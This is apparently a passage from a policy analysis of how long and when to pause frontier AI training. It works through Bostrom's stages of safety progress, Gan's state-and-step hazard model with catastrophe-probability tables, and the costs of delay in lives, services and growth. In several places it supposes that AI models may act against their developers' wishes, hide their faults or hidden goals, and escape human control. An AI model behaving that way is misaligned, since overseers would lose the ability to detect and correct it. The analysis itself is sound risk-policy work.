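In his account of diminishing returns, Bostrom separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, from any deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not know what the real system will look like, so he assumes moderate progress. When it arrives, they get a "safety windfall" because they can examine the real system, run it under tight restrictions, and use its abilities for safety research. He then divides the pause into four stages.

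| Stage of the pause | How long it lasts | Safety progress | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast | Researchers can work on the real system for the first time |
| 2b | About a year | Fast | The easiest fixes are gone, but the real system and advanced AI tools still help |
| 2c | Several years | Moderate, as before AGI | Harder problems cancel out the advantage of having the system |
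| 2d | Indefinitely | Very slow | Only basic research and new designs are left |

In the mathematics, safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk per year within each stage. This corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). If p₀ is the risk at the start, the risk after time Δt in each stage is

p = p₀ × e^(−Σ r Δt),

where Σ adds up the stages so far. Suppose, purely for illustration, that g is 80 percent in stage 2a, 50 percent in 2b and 20 percent in 2c. A month of work then removes about 13 percent of the remaining risk in the first stage, 6 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. The gain also shrinks within each stage, because each month removes a share of a risk that is already smaller.

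Testing has diminishing returns. In another version of the model, Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 95 percent risk will almost certainly fail one of the first few tests. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten, so a few tests cannot tell them apart. Distinguishing them with a 5 percent error rate either way would take roughly 130 independent tests. A short pause with good tests can therefore rule out the most dangerous systems, but it provides much less information about the moderately dangerous ones.

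Bostrom's stages are assumptions about how research goes, and he offers no data for their lengths. The 2026 figures fit a burst of early progress, since both OpenAI and Anthropic greatly reduced a known fault within months. Something like the windfall may also happen before AGI, whenever a new model shows a new kind of misbehaviour. If each generation of models brings a burst of easy progress, several short pauses at different levels of capability would improve safety more than a single pause of the same total length, which would favour a waiting period after each new model. Kokotajlo also expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence.

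If most of the safety gains come only with the final system, extra time is least useful early on. Bostrom thinks a pause of a given length probably improves safety much more at a late stage, ideally when AGI is ready but not yet in general use. He also warns that an early pause could make people think pauses are pointless and leave them less willing to stop later, when it would help more. But a late pause requires developers to stop when the commercial and military value of continuing is highest, and when a model may already be able to hide its faults.

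### Why later months may buy more

Some safety research is useful only once every step is complete. Bostrom's model doesn't capture this because it treats safety progress as continuous, so that even a short pause achieves something. Suppose that aligning a new kind of model requires a theory, trials on small models, a full training run and then an audit, and that each step takes six months. An 18-month pause would end just before the audit, and the developer would restart with an unaudited method. Extending the pause by six months would do more for safety than the first 18 months. Researchers could still finish the audit after the restart, but by then the developer might have moved on to a model with a different design.

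The restarts that Kokotajlo expects would make the chain longer and its length harder to predict. A government that set a fixed pause could easily end it one step short without knowing it. On this view a pause that is too short is mostly wasted, whereas under Bostrom's assumptions the first weeks are the most useful. Both views could be right about different kinds of work. Tightening security and correcting known misbehaviour bring benefits early, while a reliable way to detect hidden goals may be of little use until it is finished.

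Later months may also be more productive because AI does more of the work. A full pause limits this effect, since the AIs doing research cannot become more capable while nobody may train stronger models. Developers can still run more copies of them. If a developer's compute doubles every nine months, it could run about 2.5 times as many copies after a year. But people still have to check the results, and the number of people who can do so grows slowly. These limits are part of the case for pausing as late as *AI 2040* does, at the level of top human experts.

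METR found that capabilities progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, but this doesn't establish how much AI speeds up safety work. Researchers can often measure within days whether a change made a model more capable, but they may have no reliable way to measure whether a change removed hidden goals. AI could produce ideas and experiments much faster in both fields and still speed up safety research less, because people would have trouble telling good safety results from bad ones.

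Some safety researchers think that who runs a pause matters more than how long it lasts. They guess that good management could make safety research more than ten times faster than bad management, because they expect AIs to do most of the research. The pace would then depend on which models the managers dare to use and how well they can check the findings. Good managers would also have to keep the research secure, because a rival who stole a more capable model could force the pause to end.

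A longer pause also lets managers do the research with weaker, safer models. In one hypothetical example from this debate, three models speed up research by 10, 20 and 40 times and carry a 0.2, 1 and 5 percent chance of catastrophe per year, respectively. Twenty years' worth of ordinary research would take two years with the weakest model, at a total risk of 0.4 percent, one year with the middle model, at 1 percent, or six months with the strongest, at 2.5 percent. In this example, a government that can hold a pause for two years instead of six months can get the same research done at about a sixth of the risk.

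All this assumes that AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. Some people disagree and think an AI that could even double the speed of the important research would already pose a serious threat. Governments would then have to pause earlier and leave most of the work to humans, which would take decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. How a pause is managed hardly matters to anyone who thinks a catastrophe will follow soon after it ends, whatever researchers achieve in the meantime. On that view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause, because it gives people three more years of life instead of one.

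## How the risk of catastrophe changes with each added month

Another month of pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by giving researchers time to learn how to make later AI models safer, but it also raises the risk because existing models remain dangerous during that month. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, weighs these effects in a model that gives a probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, for any length of pause. The model's inputs are judgments, so its percentages are not forecasts.

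### Capability, safety knowledge and two kinds of hazard

A lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. Its capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI over the 18-month takeoff. F grows slowly for a year and reaches 0.5 only at month 15.1. Growth speeds up because compute keeps growing and better models do better research.

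Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero. The knowledge lasts, so what researchers learn from today's model also protects people from later and stronger ones. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 to S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. At any moment the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where pace is the capability gained per month.

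h(F) is the state hazard, the danger for each month that a model of capability F exists. A model can act against its developers' wishes, and it gets more chances to do so the longer people use it. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Because the formula multiplies k(F) by the pace, step hazard adds up with capability gained rather than with time.

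Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates state risk with asteroid strikes, which become more likely the longer people wait, and step risk with the creation of the first superintelligence, which would bring a single spike of danger. Gan compares the takeoff to climbing a mountain, where state risk is like the cold and thin air that wear a climber down every day, and step risk is like the chance of a fall, which depends on the distance climbed.

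Suppose a lab takes 20 months instead of 10 to cross the same range of capability and learns nothing about safety. It faces the same step hazard but twice the state hazard, so going slowly has increased the total risk. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard of the newest AI model continues. In this risk model, extra time reduces risk mainly through what researchers learn.

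Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. The hazard therefore rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 a month at the end. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

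The AI Futures Project gave the figures of 75 percent risk at full speed and 40 percent risk under a risk-ceiling regime "for the sake of example." It said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would go and how hard alignment would be, and it did not apply the 40 percent figure to a pause.

Gan estimates how much protection a month of safety research provides by treating that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause the lab keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety research, and its total compute does not grow. Afterwards it follows the path it would have followed without the pause. For such a pause to bring the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. In continuous terms, S grows by 0.0861 a month, and the hazard halves about every eight months.

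This step probably overstates the benefit of added time. The AI Futures Project expects its regime to slow companies down, and also to push them towards safer but more expensive designs and towards withdrawing a model they caught misbehaving. Gan's fit attributes the regime's entire benefit to twelve months of ordinary research.

### Risk by length of pause

For a pause of d months at the start of takeoff, the danger has two parts. The hazard after the pause is the full-speed total of 1.386, reduced by the knowledge that researchers gained. The hazard during the pause starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as they learn. Dividing 0.00235 by 0.0861 gives 0.0273, the most that the waiting itself can ever add. The total is

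H = 1.386 e^(−0.0861d) + 0.0273 (1 − e^(−0.0861d)).

For a 12-month pause, e^(−0.0861d) is 0.356. The first term is then 0.493 and the second 0.018, so H is their sum, 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent. Gan gives the results for no pause and for 12 months. The rows below for 6, 24 and 36 months come from putting those values into the same equation.

| Length of pause | Hazard after the pause | Hazard during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
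|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 0 | 75% |
| 6 months | 0.827 | 0.011 | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.493 | 0.018 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.175 | 0.024 | 18% |
| 36 months | 0.062 | 0.026 | 8% |

The first year of a moratorium lowers the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, the second by 22 and the third by about 10, because research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year.

At a starting risk of 75 percent, the benefit of each added month barely falls during the first year. The first six months lower the risk by 18 percentage points and the next six lower it by 17. Each month removes less hazard than the one before, but a given cut in hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by more when the total hazard is smaller. These effects roughly cancel for the first several months. If a government believed the risk was that high, diminishing returns would not be a reason to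 stop at three months.

### What one more month is worth

A pause could start at any point in the takeoff, and Gan derives a rule that covers them all. Let A be the hazard still ahead if the lab carries on, w the hazard per month of standing still with the current model, and m the knowledge that researchers gain per month. One more month of pause removes a fraction m of the hazard ahead and adds w. Its value, in cumulative hazard saved, is

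v = mA − w.

At the start of takeoff this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

A long pause is worth less than its number of months times v, because the later months work on a smaller danger. Multiplying v by an effective length gives the right answer. For a pause of d months the effective length is

(1 − e^(−md)) / m.

A 12-month pause counts as 7.48 effective months, so it lowers H by 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. A 24-month pause counts as 10.1 effective months, and no pause can count as more than 11.6.

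Under this rule, new knowledge shrinks the hazard ahead and the hazard of pausing in the same proportion, so v keeps its sign for as long as the pause lasts. If the first month lowers the risk, every later month lowers it too, by a smaller amount. If the first month raises the risk, so does every later month. Gan proves that, on risk alone, the best choice is either no pause of this kind or the longest one the country can sustain before a rival catches up.

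At the start of takeoff, the productivity of AI safety research would have to fall to about a fiftieth of the assumed level before another month of delay did more harm than good. Dangers that this research cannot reduce have more effect on whether a longer delay helps. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to natural and man-made risks that a safe superintelligence might end.

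When the equation includes a fixed danger of that sort, the pause has a best length. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a theoretical paper on technology and human survival, use 0.1 percent a year as the present hazard in a worked example. At that level, the best length for a pause at the start of takeoff is about seven years. At 1 percent a year, it is a little under five. Both results assume that a safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely. If it would not, delaying it does less harm, and the best pause is longer.

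### When a pause should start

A month of pause is worth less later in the takeoff, because pausing with a stronger model is more dangerous and the lab has already taken some of the risks that new knowledge could have reduced. On Gan's baseline, the value of a month, v, reaches zero at month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff. The table shows what a 12-month pause would achieve at different starting dates, calculated with the same formulas and with safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute.

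| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still, per month (w) | Value of one month (v) | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

Starting a pause six months into the takeoff adds little risk, because capability has barely increased. Starting at month 17 is much worse than never pausing, because the lab keeps a very dangerous model for a year to prepare for one more month of progress. Gan compares this to climbing, where people adjust to the altitude at base camp rather than near the summit.

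The last date when a pause would lower the risk is also hard to hit. A pause at month 15 lowers the risk by 8 points, but one at month 17 raises it by 15. Officials would have to tell these dates apart while capability was rising faster than ever. The last date depends on assumptions about where the danger comes from. If it all came from having a model rather than from moving to a stronger one, the date would be about a month earlier. If it all came from moving to stronger models, holding capability constant would be safe, and a pause would lower the risk at any date before the end.

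The same formula shows how much safety research must achieve for a pause to help. At the start of takeoff, it needs to remove only 0.2 percent of later hazard per month. The requirement rises to 1.4 percent at month 12, 5 percent at month 15 and 24 percent at month 17. Someone who doubts that safety research achieves much should therefore support a pause only if it comes early.

Month 0 has not arrived. In August, members of the AI Futures Project had median estimates for the Automated Coder that ranged from 2027 to 2030. A pause today would mostly lengthen the time before takeoff rather than the takeoff itself. The group thinks that could be good or bad, depending on where the danger lies. But it warns against waiting for the milestone, because governments may change their minds, or may not agree that AI has reached it until AI has passed more dangerous ones. Starting early would also give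 officials practice.

### The case for a later start

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both expect time late in the takeoff to be worth more than time early on. Gan rules this out in the baseline by assuming that research productivity stays constant and early knowledge keeps its full value. Relaxing both assumptions can reverse the baseline's result.

Suppose that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and that half of the knowledge gained at the start has lost its value by then because the models have changed. For a 12-month pause that moves the lab's research compute into safety, Gan finds that the best starting date becomes month 9.2. Pausing then cuts the risk from 75 to 27 percent, while pausing at the start cuts it to 30 percent.

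By month 9.2, capability has covered 18 percent of its range, but only 6 percent of the danger of proceeding at full speed has passed. Research is 22 percent more productive than at the start, and more of the resulting knowledge stays useful because less change lies ahead. Pausing then instead of at month 0 leaves the lab with about 39 percent more useful knowledge at the end.

Either change alone does little to justify waiting. If productivity triples but knowledge lasts, the best start is still month 0. If half the knowledge fades but productivity stays constant, it is month 2.1, and waiting until then gains only 0.03 points. A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. With a 36-month takeoff and both changes, the best start is month 26.1, and the pause then lowers the risk by 50 points, compared with 44 if it starts at month 0.

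The five-year pause in *AI 2040* would come later still, close to where Gan's capability scale ends. On Gan's numbers, the state hazard at that level is about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month of the pause. The planners expect guards to contain such AIs, which would greatly lower the state hazard. They also want the time to prepare for superintelligence, and Gan's baseline stops counting danger before superintelligence arrives.

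Gan tests a version in which the danger continues after takeoff. A lag on research models that adds a year's delay, mostly late in the takeoff, lowers the risk by 7 points in the baseline and by 30 points in this version. The disagreement over whether to pause early or late therefore depends on how well people could contain a strong model that nobody is improving, and on how much danger lies beyond expert level.

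### Why more chips help less than more months

A lab could also learn faster during a pause by giving safety research more compute. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example what a lab finds out by watching the models its customers use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute that safety gets. If s is the share of compute in safety research, learning runs at

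0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

times its usual speed. Moving all the lab's compute into safety multiplies the share by 20 and the speed of learning by only 2.74. The square root and the even split are both illustrative choices.

For a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, these speeds give the following results.

| Use of compute during the pause | Safety share | Speed of learning | Probability of catastrophe |
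|---|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 0% | 0.5 | 57% |
| Safety keeps its usual share | 5% | 1 | 40% |
| Research compute moves to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 15% |
| Everything goes to safety | 100% | 2.74 | 9% |

Doubling the length of a pause doubles the knowledge researchers gain, but doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent raises it by only 21 percent. How a lab uses its chips still matters, because a year-long pause with all chips serving customers lowers the risk only about as much as a six-month pause at the usual safety share. In Gan's formula, a pause stays worthwhile until month 16.7 if the lab moves its research compute to safety, and until month 14.8 if all its chips serve customers.

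These figures assume that the lab follows the replay identity after the pause. If it returns to spending half its compute on research, it has less time to learn on the way. In Gan's simulations, this raises the risk from 15 to 20 percent after a pause with extra safety research. A pause in which all compute serves customers does much worse. If the lab then restarts without limits, such a pause lowers the risk by only 12 points, even at its best starting date.

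Some of the protection does not require a pause. In the same simulations, moving compute from customers to safety while capability research continues at full speed lowers the risk by 29 points. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, explains that taking the compute from customers leaves every new capability on its original date, while taking it from capability research slows the frontier. In both cases, knowledge that the lab gains early protects more of what follows. A pause is worth having only for the protection it adds to measures like this one.

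### If the assumed numbers are wrong

The most important assumption is the productivity of safety research, which rests on a single invented pair of percentages. Gan varies this assumption and also reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. To support these lower figures, Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The table applies the equation for a pause at the start of takeoff to each case.

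| Assumption | No pause | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 75% | 57% | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| Safety research half as productive | 75% | 66% | 57% | 41% | 29% |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 75% | 71% | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 75% | 75% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
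| Full-speed risk of 10% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Full-speed risk of 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

If safety research is less productive, a pause reduces risk less, but the benefit of each added year also falls more slowly. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the third year lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost as much as the first, about 8 points each. A government that learned safety research was hard might therefore want a longer pause, provided the research still achieved something.

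Each month of a pause brings less benefit if the starting risk is lower. The first year lowers the risk by 35 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, by 15 points if it is 25 percent and by 3 points if it is 5 percent. The proportions barely change because Gan assumes in the reruns that a year's pause always cuts hazard by the same fraction. The true relationship is unknown. If the risk is low because alignment is easy, researchers might remove most of it in a few months, and a long pause would then add little benefit.

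Research productivity may also change during the pause. If it fell to a quarter of its initial level after the first year, roughly the pattern that Bostrom's phases suggest, the risk would be 33 percent after two years and 28 percent after three, instead of 18 and 8. The third year would reduce the risk by only about 6 points. For pauses of more than a year, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether research stays as productive as it was in the first year, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

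The length of the takeoff affects the fit much less. With a 36-month takeoff, Gan finds that a month of research must remove about 8.1 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3. The assumption that knowledge lasts matters more. If half of it fades by the end of takeoff, a pause at the start that moves research compute into safety lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60.

### Risk that grows with time and risk that grows with progress

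Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their simplest model, the risk of catastrophe at any given time depends only on the level of technology. Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk or, if catastrophe is certain anyway, leaves it unchanged. Stopping forever makes catastrophe certain in this model, because any constant risk above zero eventually leads to one.

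They then make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The total risk of crossing a given range of technology is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1, so halving the speed multiplies the risk by 2^(1−ζ). This doubles the risk if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and halves it if ζ is 2. State hazard in Gan's model corresponds to ζ = 0 and step hazard to ζ = 1, so Gan's results include no benefit from going slowly in itself. A value above 1 would mean that several new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together than one after another. That seems plausible for AI, since testers examining several new models at once have less time for each.

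The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth raises the risk of the transition when hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. 2PM reads the paper as a case against slowing down in general, and argues that waiting while danger exists only prolongs people's exposure to it.

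That conclusion follows only if waiting makes nothing safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their result to a balanced speed-up of all technologies, and they give an example in which it fails. The hazard in that example is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time, regardless of the level of technology. People may survive if technology grows slowly enough to keep the total risk finite, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows too fast for the safety factor to keep up. A pause on frontier training is an attempt to use this exception by holding back one technology while safety research continues. Gan's stock of knowledge plays the role of the safety factor, which is why the two models give different results for delay.

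They also disagree about what makes safety improve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument, progress makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. That assumes governments respond sensibly to risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slowing down safer. Rising wealth also takes decades to make governments more cautious, whereas the takeoff in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months.

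The value of ζ also matters for the restart. With compute growing, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if safety research achieves nothing. The wait adds 0.028 of hazard, but the lab restarts with more compute, crosses the later and more dangerous levels faster, and so avoids 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 adds more hazard than it avoids, and one that begins at month 15 raises the risk by almost 8 points.

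This small gain depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. Suppose one lab covers a range of capability steadily in 20 months, while another pauses for 10 months and then covers the same range in the next 10. If ζ is 1, both face the same step hazard. If ζ is 2, the lab that paused faces twice as much, and its safety research during the pause would have to halve the hazard just to offset the faster pace. At Gan's assumed rate, that would take eight of the ten months.

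## What a longer pause costs in delayed benefits

A pause on frontier training delays any benefits stronger models would have brought, such as new treatments or faster economic growth. Existing models stay on sale, and businesses that have barely begun to use AI can keep learning how. The loss from a pause is therefore the difference between the benefits from stronger models and those from existing models over the same period.

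### Moving chips to customers

Companies can narrow that gap by serving customers with the chips that training no longer needs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least about two thirds on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic reports that customers want more compute than it can supply.

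The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has built a pacing proposal around this idea. Governments would set danger thresholds for automated AI research and encourage any company that crossed one to move compute and staff to serving customers, to safety research, or to applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The institute thinks this need not slow innovation overall, because spreading existing AI more widely would be hugely valuable. It also worries that without a plan, alarmed politicians might ban new data centres, which would delay the benefits as well as the risky research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that any plan to move researchers and chips should keep AI companies commercially viable.

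Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the value of the freed chips. It measures the monthly value of a lab's services as the square root of model quality times the compute that serves customers, so four times the compute doubles the value. If customers got all of the lab's compute during a pause instead of their usual 45 percent, the same model would be worth 1.49 times as much to them. Without a pause, better models would not match that gain until about month 13 of the takeoff. On these assumptions, customers would get about 28 percent more value during a one-year pause at the start of takeoff than without it. They would lose value later because each better model would arrive a year late.

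This works only if customers can use more than twice as many chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and suggests that compute built for training might be an example.

### Lives lost during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent a share s of these deaths, a year's delay costs s × 62 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive. A year's delay therefore saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by

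s × 62 million ÷ 8.3 billion.

For a one-year delay, the threshold is about 0.75 percentage points if AI would prevent every death and about 0.08 if it would prevent a tenth of them. For a one-month delay, the thresholds are about 0.06 and 0.006 points.

Gan's estimates of how much a pause lowers risk are mostly far above these thresholds. Even if the full-speed risk is only 5 percent, the first year of a pause lowers it by about 3 points. But the reductions from later years can fall below the thresholds. In the same case, the third year lowers the risk by only about 0.4 points, which is too little to justify the delay if AI would prevent every death, but enough if it would prevent a tenth of deaths. A loss of human control might not kill everyone, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards the pause.

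Opinions vary widely on how much AI will improve health. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet Amodei still wants to slow AI development. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford researcher also expects AI to lengthen lives, through faster drug discovery and better care for chronic diseases like diabetes. But the researcher expects progress on dementia to lag far behind, which would leave more old people needing care.

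*s* should include only the deaths that stronger models would prevent and existing ones would not, so it is smaller for a pause than for AI as a whole. It could also shrink if the pause came later, because very capable AIs could go on doing medical research during a pause at the level of top human experts, like the one in *AI 2040*.

The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose each person AI saved would live ten more years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI would have prevented every death, a year's delay would then lose 620 million years of life, compared with 332 billion for extinction, and the threshold would fall from 0.75 percentage points to 0.19. Age matters much less if AI can reverse ageing, because an 85-year-old would then gain about as much as a child. Bostrom makes this kind of assumption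 when he derives his recommended delays, using a life expectancy of about 1,400 years after a successful launch.

Counting only deaths also leaves out quality of life. AI could relieve pain, disability and poverty in people who would have survived anyway, and a delay would prolong them. Including these harms would raise the threshold.

Treatments also take years to reach patients, but this affects the timing of deaths from a delay more than their number. Suppose a new model leads to treatments that reach everyone gradually over ten years. A one-year pause delays the whole process by a year, so the total loss is still one year of the full benefit. A pause does less harm if clinical trials and factories, rather than a lack of ideas, are slowing medicine. During the pause, doctors could test and distribute treatments that existing AI had helped to find, so fewer would be waiting when training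 resumed.

### Discounting

Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones, which is called discounting. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a $100 benefit counts as $97 if it comes in a year and $74 if it comes in ten. They do this partly because money can earn interest in the meantime. Some people also care less about a benefit just because it comes later, which Bostrom calls pure time preference.

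Discounting reduces the weight of the benefits lost to delay when those benefits are far away. If the deaths caused by a pause today would occur mainly ten years from now, a 3 percent rate lowers the threshold from 0.75 points to about 0.56, while a catastrophe in the next year or two keeps nearly its full weight. Discounting affects very long lives much more. Without it, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. At 3 percent, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 23, so the longer life is worth only 1.4 times as much. Bostrom therefore finds that discounting usually favours waiting longer. The effect can reverse if life after AI would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people would want the improvement soon.

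Whether to discount lives at all is a moral question. A government that refuses to do so should use the undiscounted thresholds.

### Lost services

Gan adds up the value of a lab's services over the five years from the start of takeoff, discounted at 3 percent, and compares it with the total at full speed. Under the most cautious policy in the paper, the lab puts all its compute into safety for a year, then repeats the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute and keeps the rest in safety work, so customers get nothing for 30 months. Customers lose all the service value of the first two years, but only 13 percent of the five-year total.

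Customers lose much less value when the first phase is shorter. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the policy of this kind that loses the least value while staying within the scenario's risk ceiling begins with 7.5 months of work on safety alone. The lab then gives customers 39 percent of its compute. They lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but about half of the value of the first two years. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for the most cautious policy and 75 percent at full speed.

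The five-year losses look small because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. By the end of the fifth year, the lab has about 1,000 times as much compute as at the start, so services at the end far exceed what customers missed early on. If compute grew more slowly, the early losses would be a larger share of the total.

Gan's figures also leave out the chance that a catastrophe ends the services altogether. Judged by services alone, a policy that gave up 13 percent of them but removed nearly all the risk would leave customers better off on average only if the risk at full speed were above roughly 13 percent.

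The loss from a pause also depends on how long it lasts. The table applies Gan's formulas to a pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, customers get all the compute. Afterwards, the lab repeats the full-speed path with its usual safety share, and customers get the spare compute.

| Length of pause | Five-year service value lost | Loss for each month added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
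| 6 months | 1.1% | 0.2 points |
| 12 months | 3.0% | 0.3 points |
| 24 months | 10.1% | 0.6 points |
| 36 months | 24.5% | 1.2 points |

Doubling the pause from one year to two more than triples the loss. A longer pause delays the strongest models until the lab has many more chips, when each month without those models is a larger loss to customers. If compute did not grow and nobody discounted future benefits, the loss would be the same every month. The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which concerns delays to publishing models' parameters, assumes a fixed loss per year of delay. In Gan's scenario, that would understate the loss from long pauses.

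An unrestrained restart would cost customers less, because the lab would make up part of the delay, but it would leave more risk.

In a 12-month pause, giving the chips to safety research instead of customers raises the five-year loss from 3.0 to 4.7 percent and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 57 to 9 percent. Most of the loss comes from better models arriving later, and that delay is the same in both cases.

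Customers lose even less if compute moves from them to safety without slowing research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, when most of this happens early in the takeoff, customers lose less than 0.4 percent of the five-year value and the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. In this scenario, both the loss to customers and the risk are lower than with a one-year pause in which all the chips serve customers. Slowing research makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the day when research no longer needs the chips.

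### Economic growth

Gan's index does not measure economic growth, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Amodei has predicted that annual growth in the United States will rise from about 2 percent to between 10 and 15 percent. The Oxford researcher in The Korea Times calls such hopes an illusion, arguing that manufacturing, law and banking, where AI could raise output, make up only about a fifth of the economy. Even if AI doubled productivity in those sectors, the result would be a one-time 20 percent rise in total output.

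These forecasts imply very different costs for a one-year delay. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent for ten years, the economy would end up 2.1 times as large as it would have been without the boom. A delay would cost one year of that gain, or about 1.1 times what the economy would have produced in a year without the boom. If AI instead gave a one-off gain of 20 percent, the same delay would cost only 0.2 times a year's output. Neither figure includes the extra output that existing models could produce during the pause.

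So far, the gains have been closer to what sceptics expected. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the big technology companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, in The Business Times, collects forecasts from large Wall Street firms that put American growth in 2027 between 1.9 and 2.5 percent. If most companies have yet to profit from the models they can already buy, they would lose little from a pause of a few months. That would change if the next models could do much more of the work on their own.

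A pause could hurt the economy sooner by frightening investors. By some estimates, AI-related spending accounts for about half of American growth (NDTV, *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*), and share prices depend on the expectation that AI will keep advancing quickly. Slok estimates that AI investment is growing by about 0.85 percent of GDP a year, faster than housing did at the peak of its boom, and warns that it could shrink at a similar pace if demand disappoints (Asianet Newsable, *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*).

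Forecasts of an ordinary downturn in AI investment give some idea of the damage a pause could do. The consultancy Capital Economics already expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, dragging down growth (Ma, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, 2026). But it thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services holds up, and expects economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to suffer more (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). A pause that kept customers supplied would help demand hold up. Some of the money, electricity and workers now going into data centres could also move to other industries, which Slok thinks are losing them to the boom.

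A pause could still cause a sharper fall than an ordinary downturn, because investors would lose the prospect of better models all at once. Much of the shock would probably come when a government announced the pause and depend on how long investors expected it to last.

### Costs to AI companies

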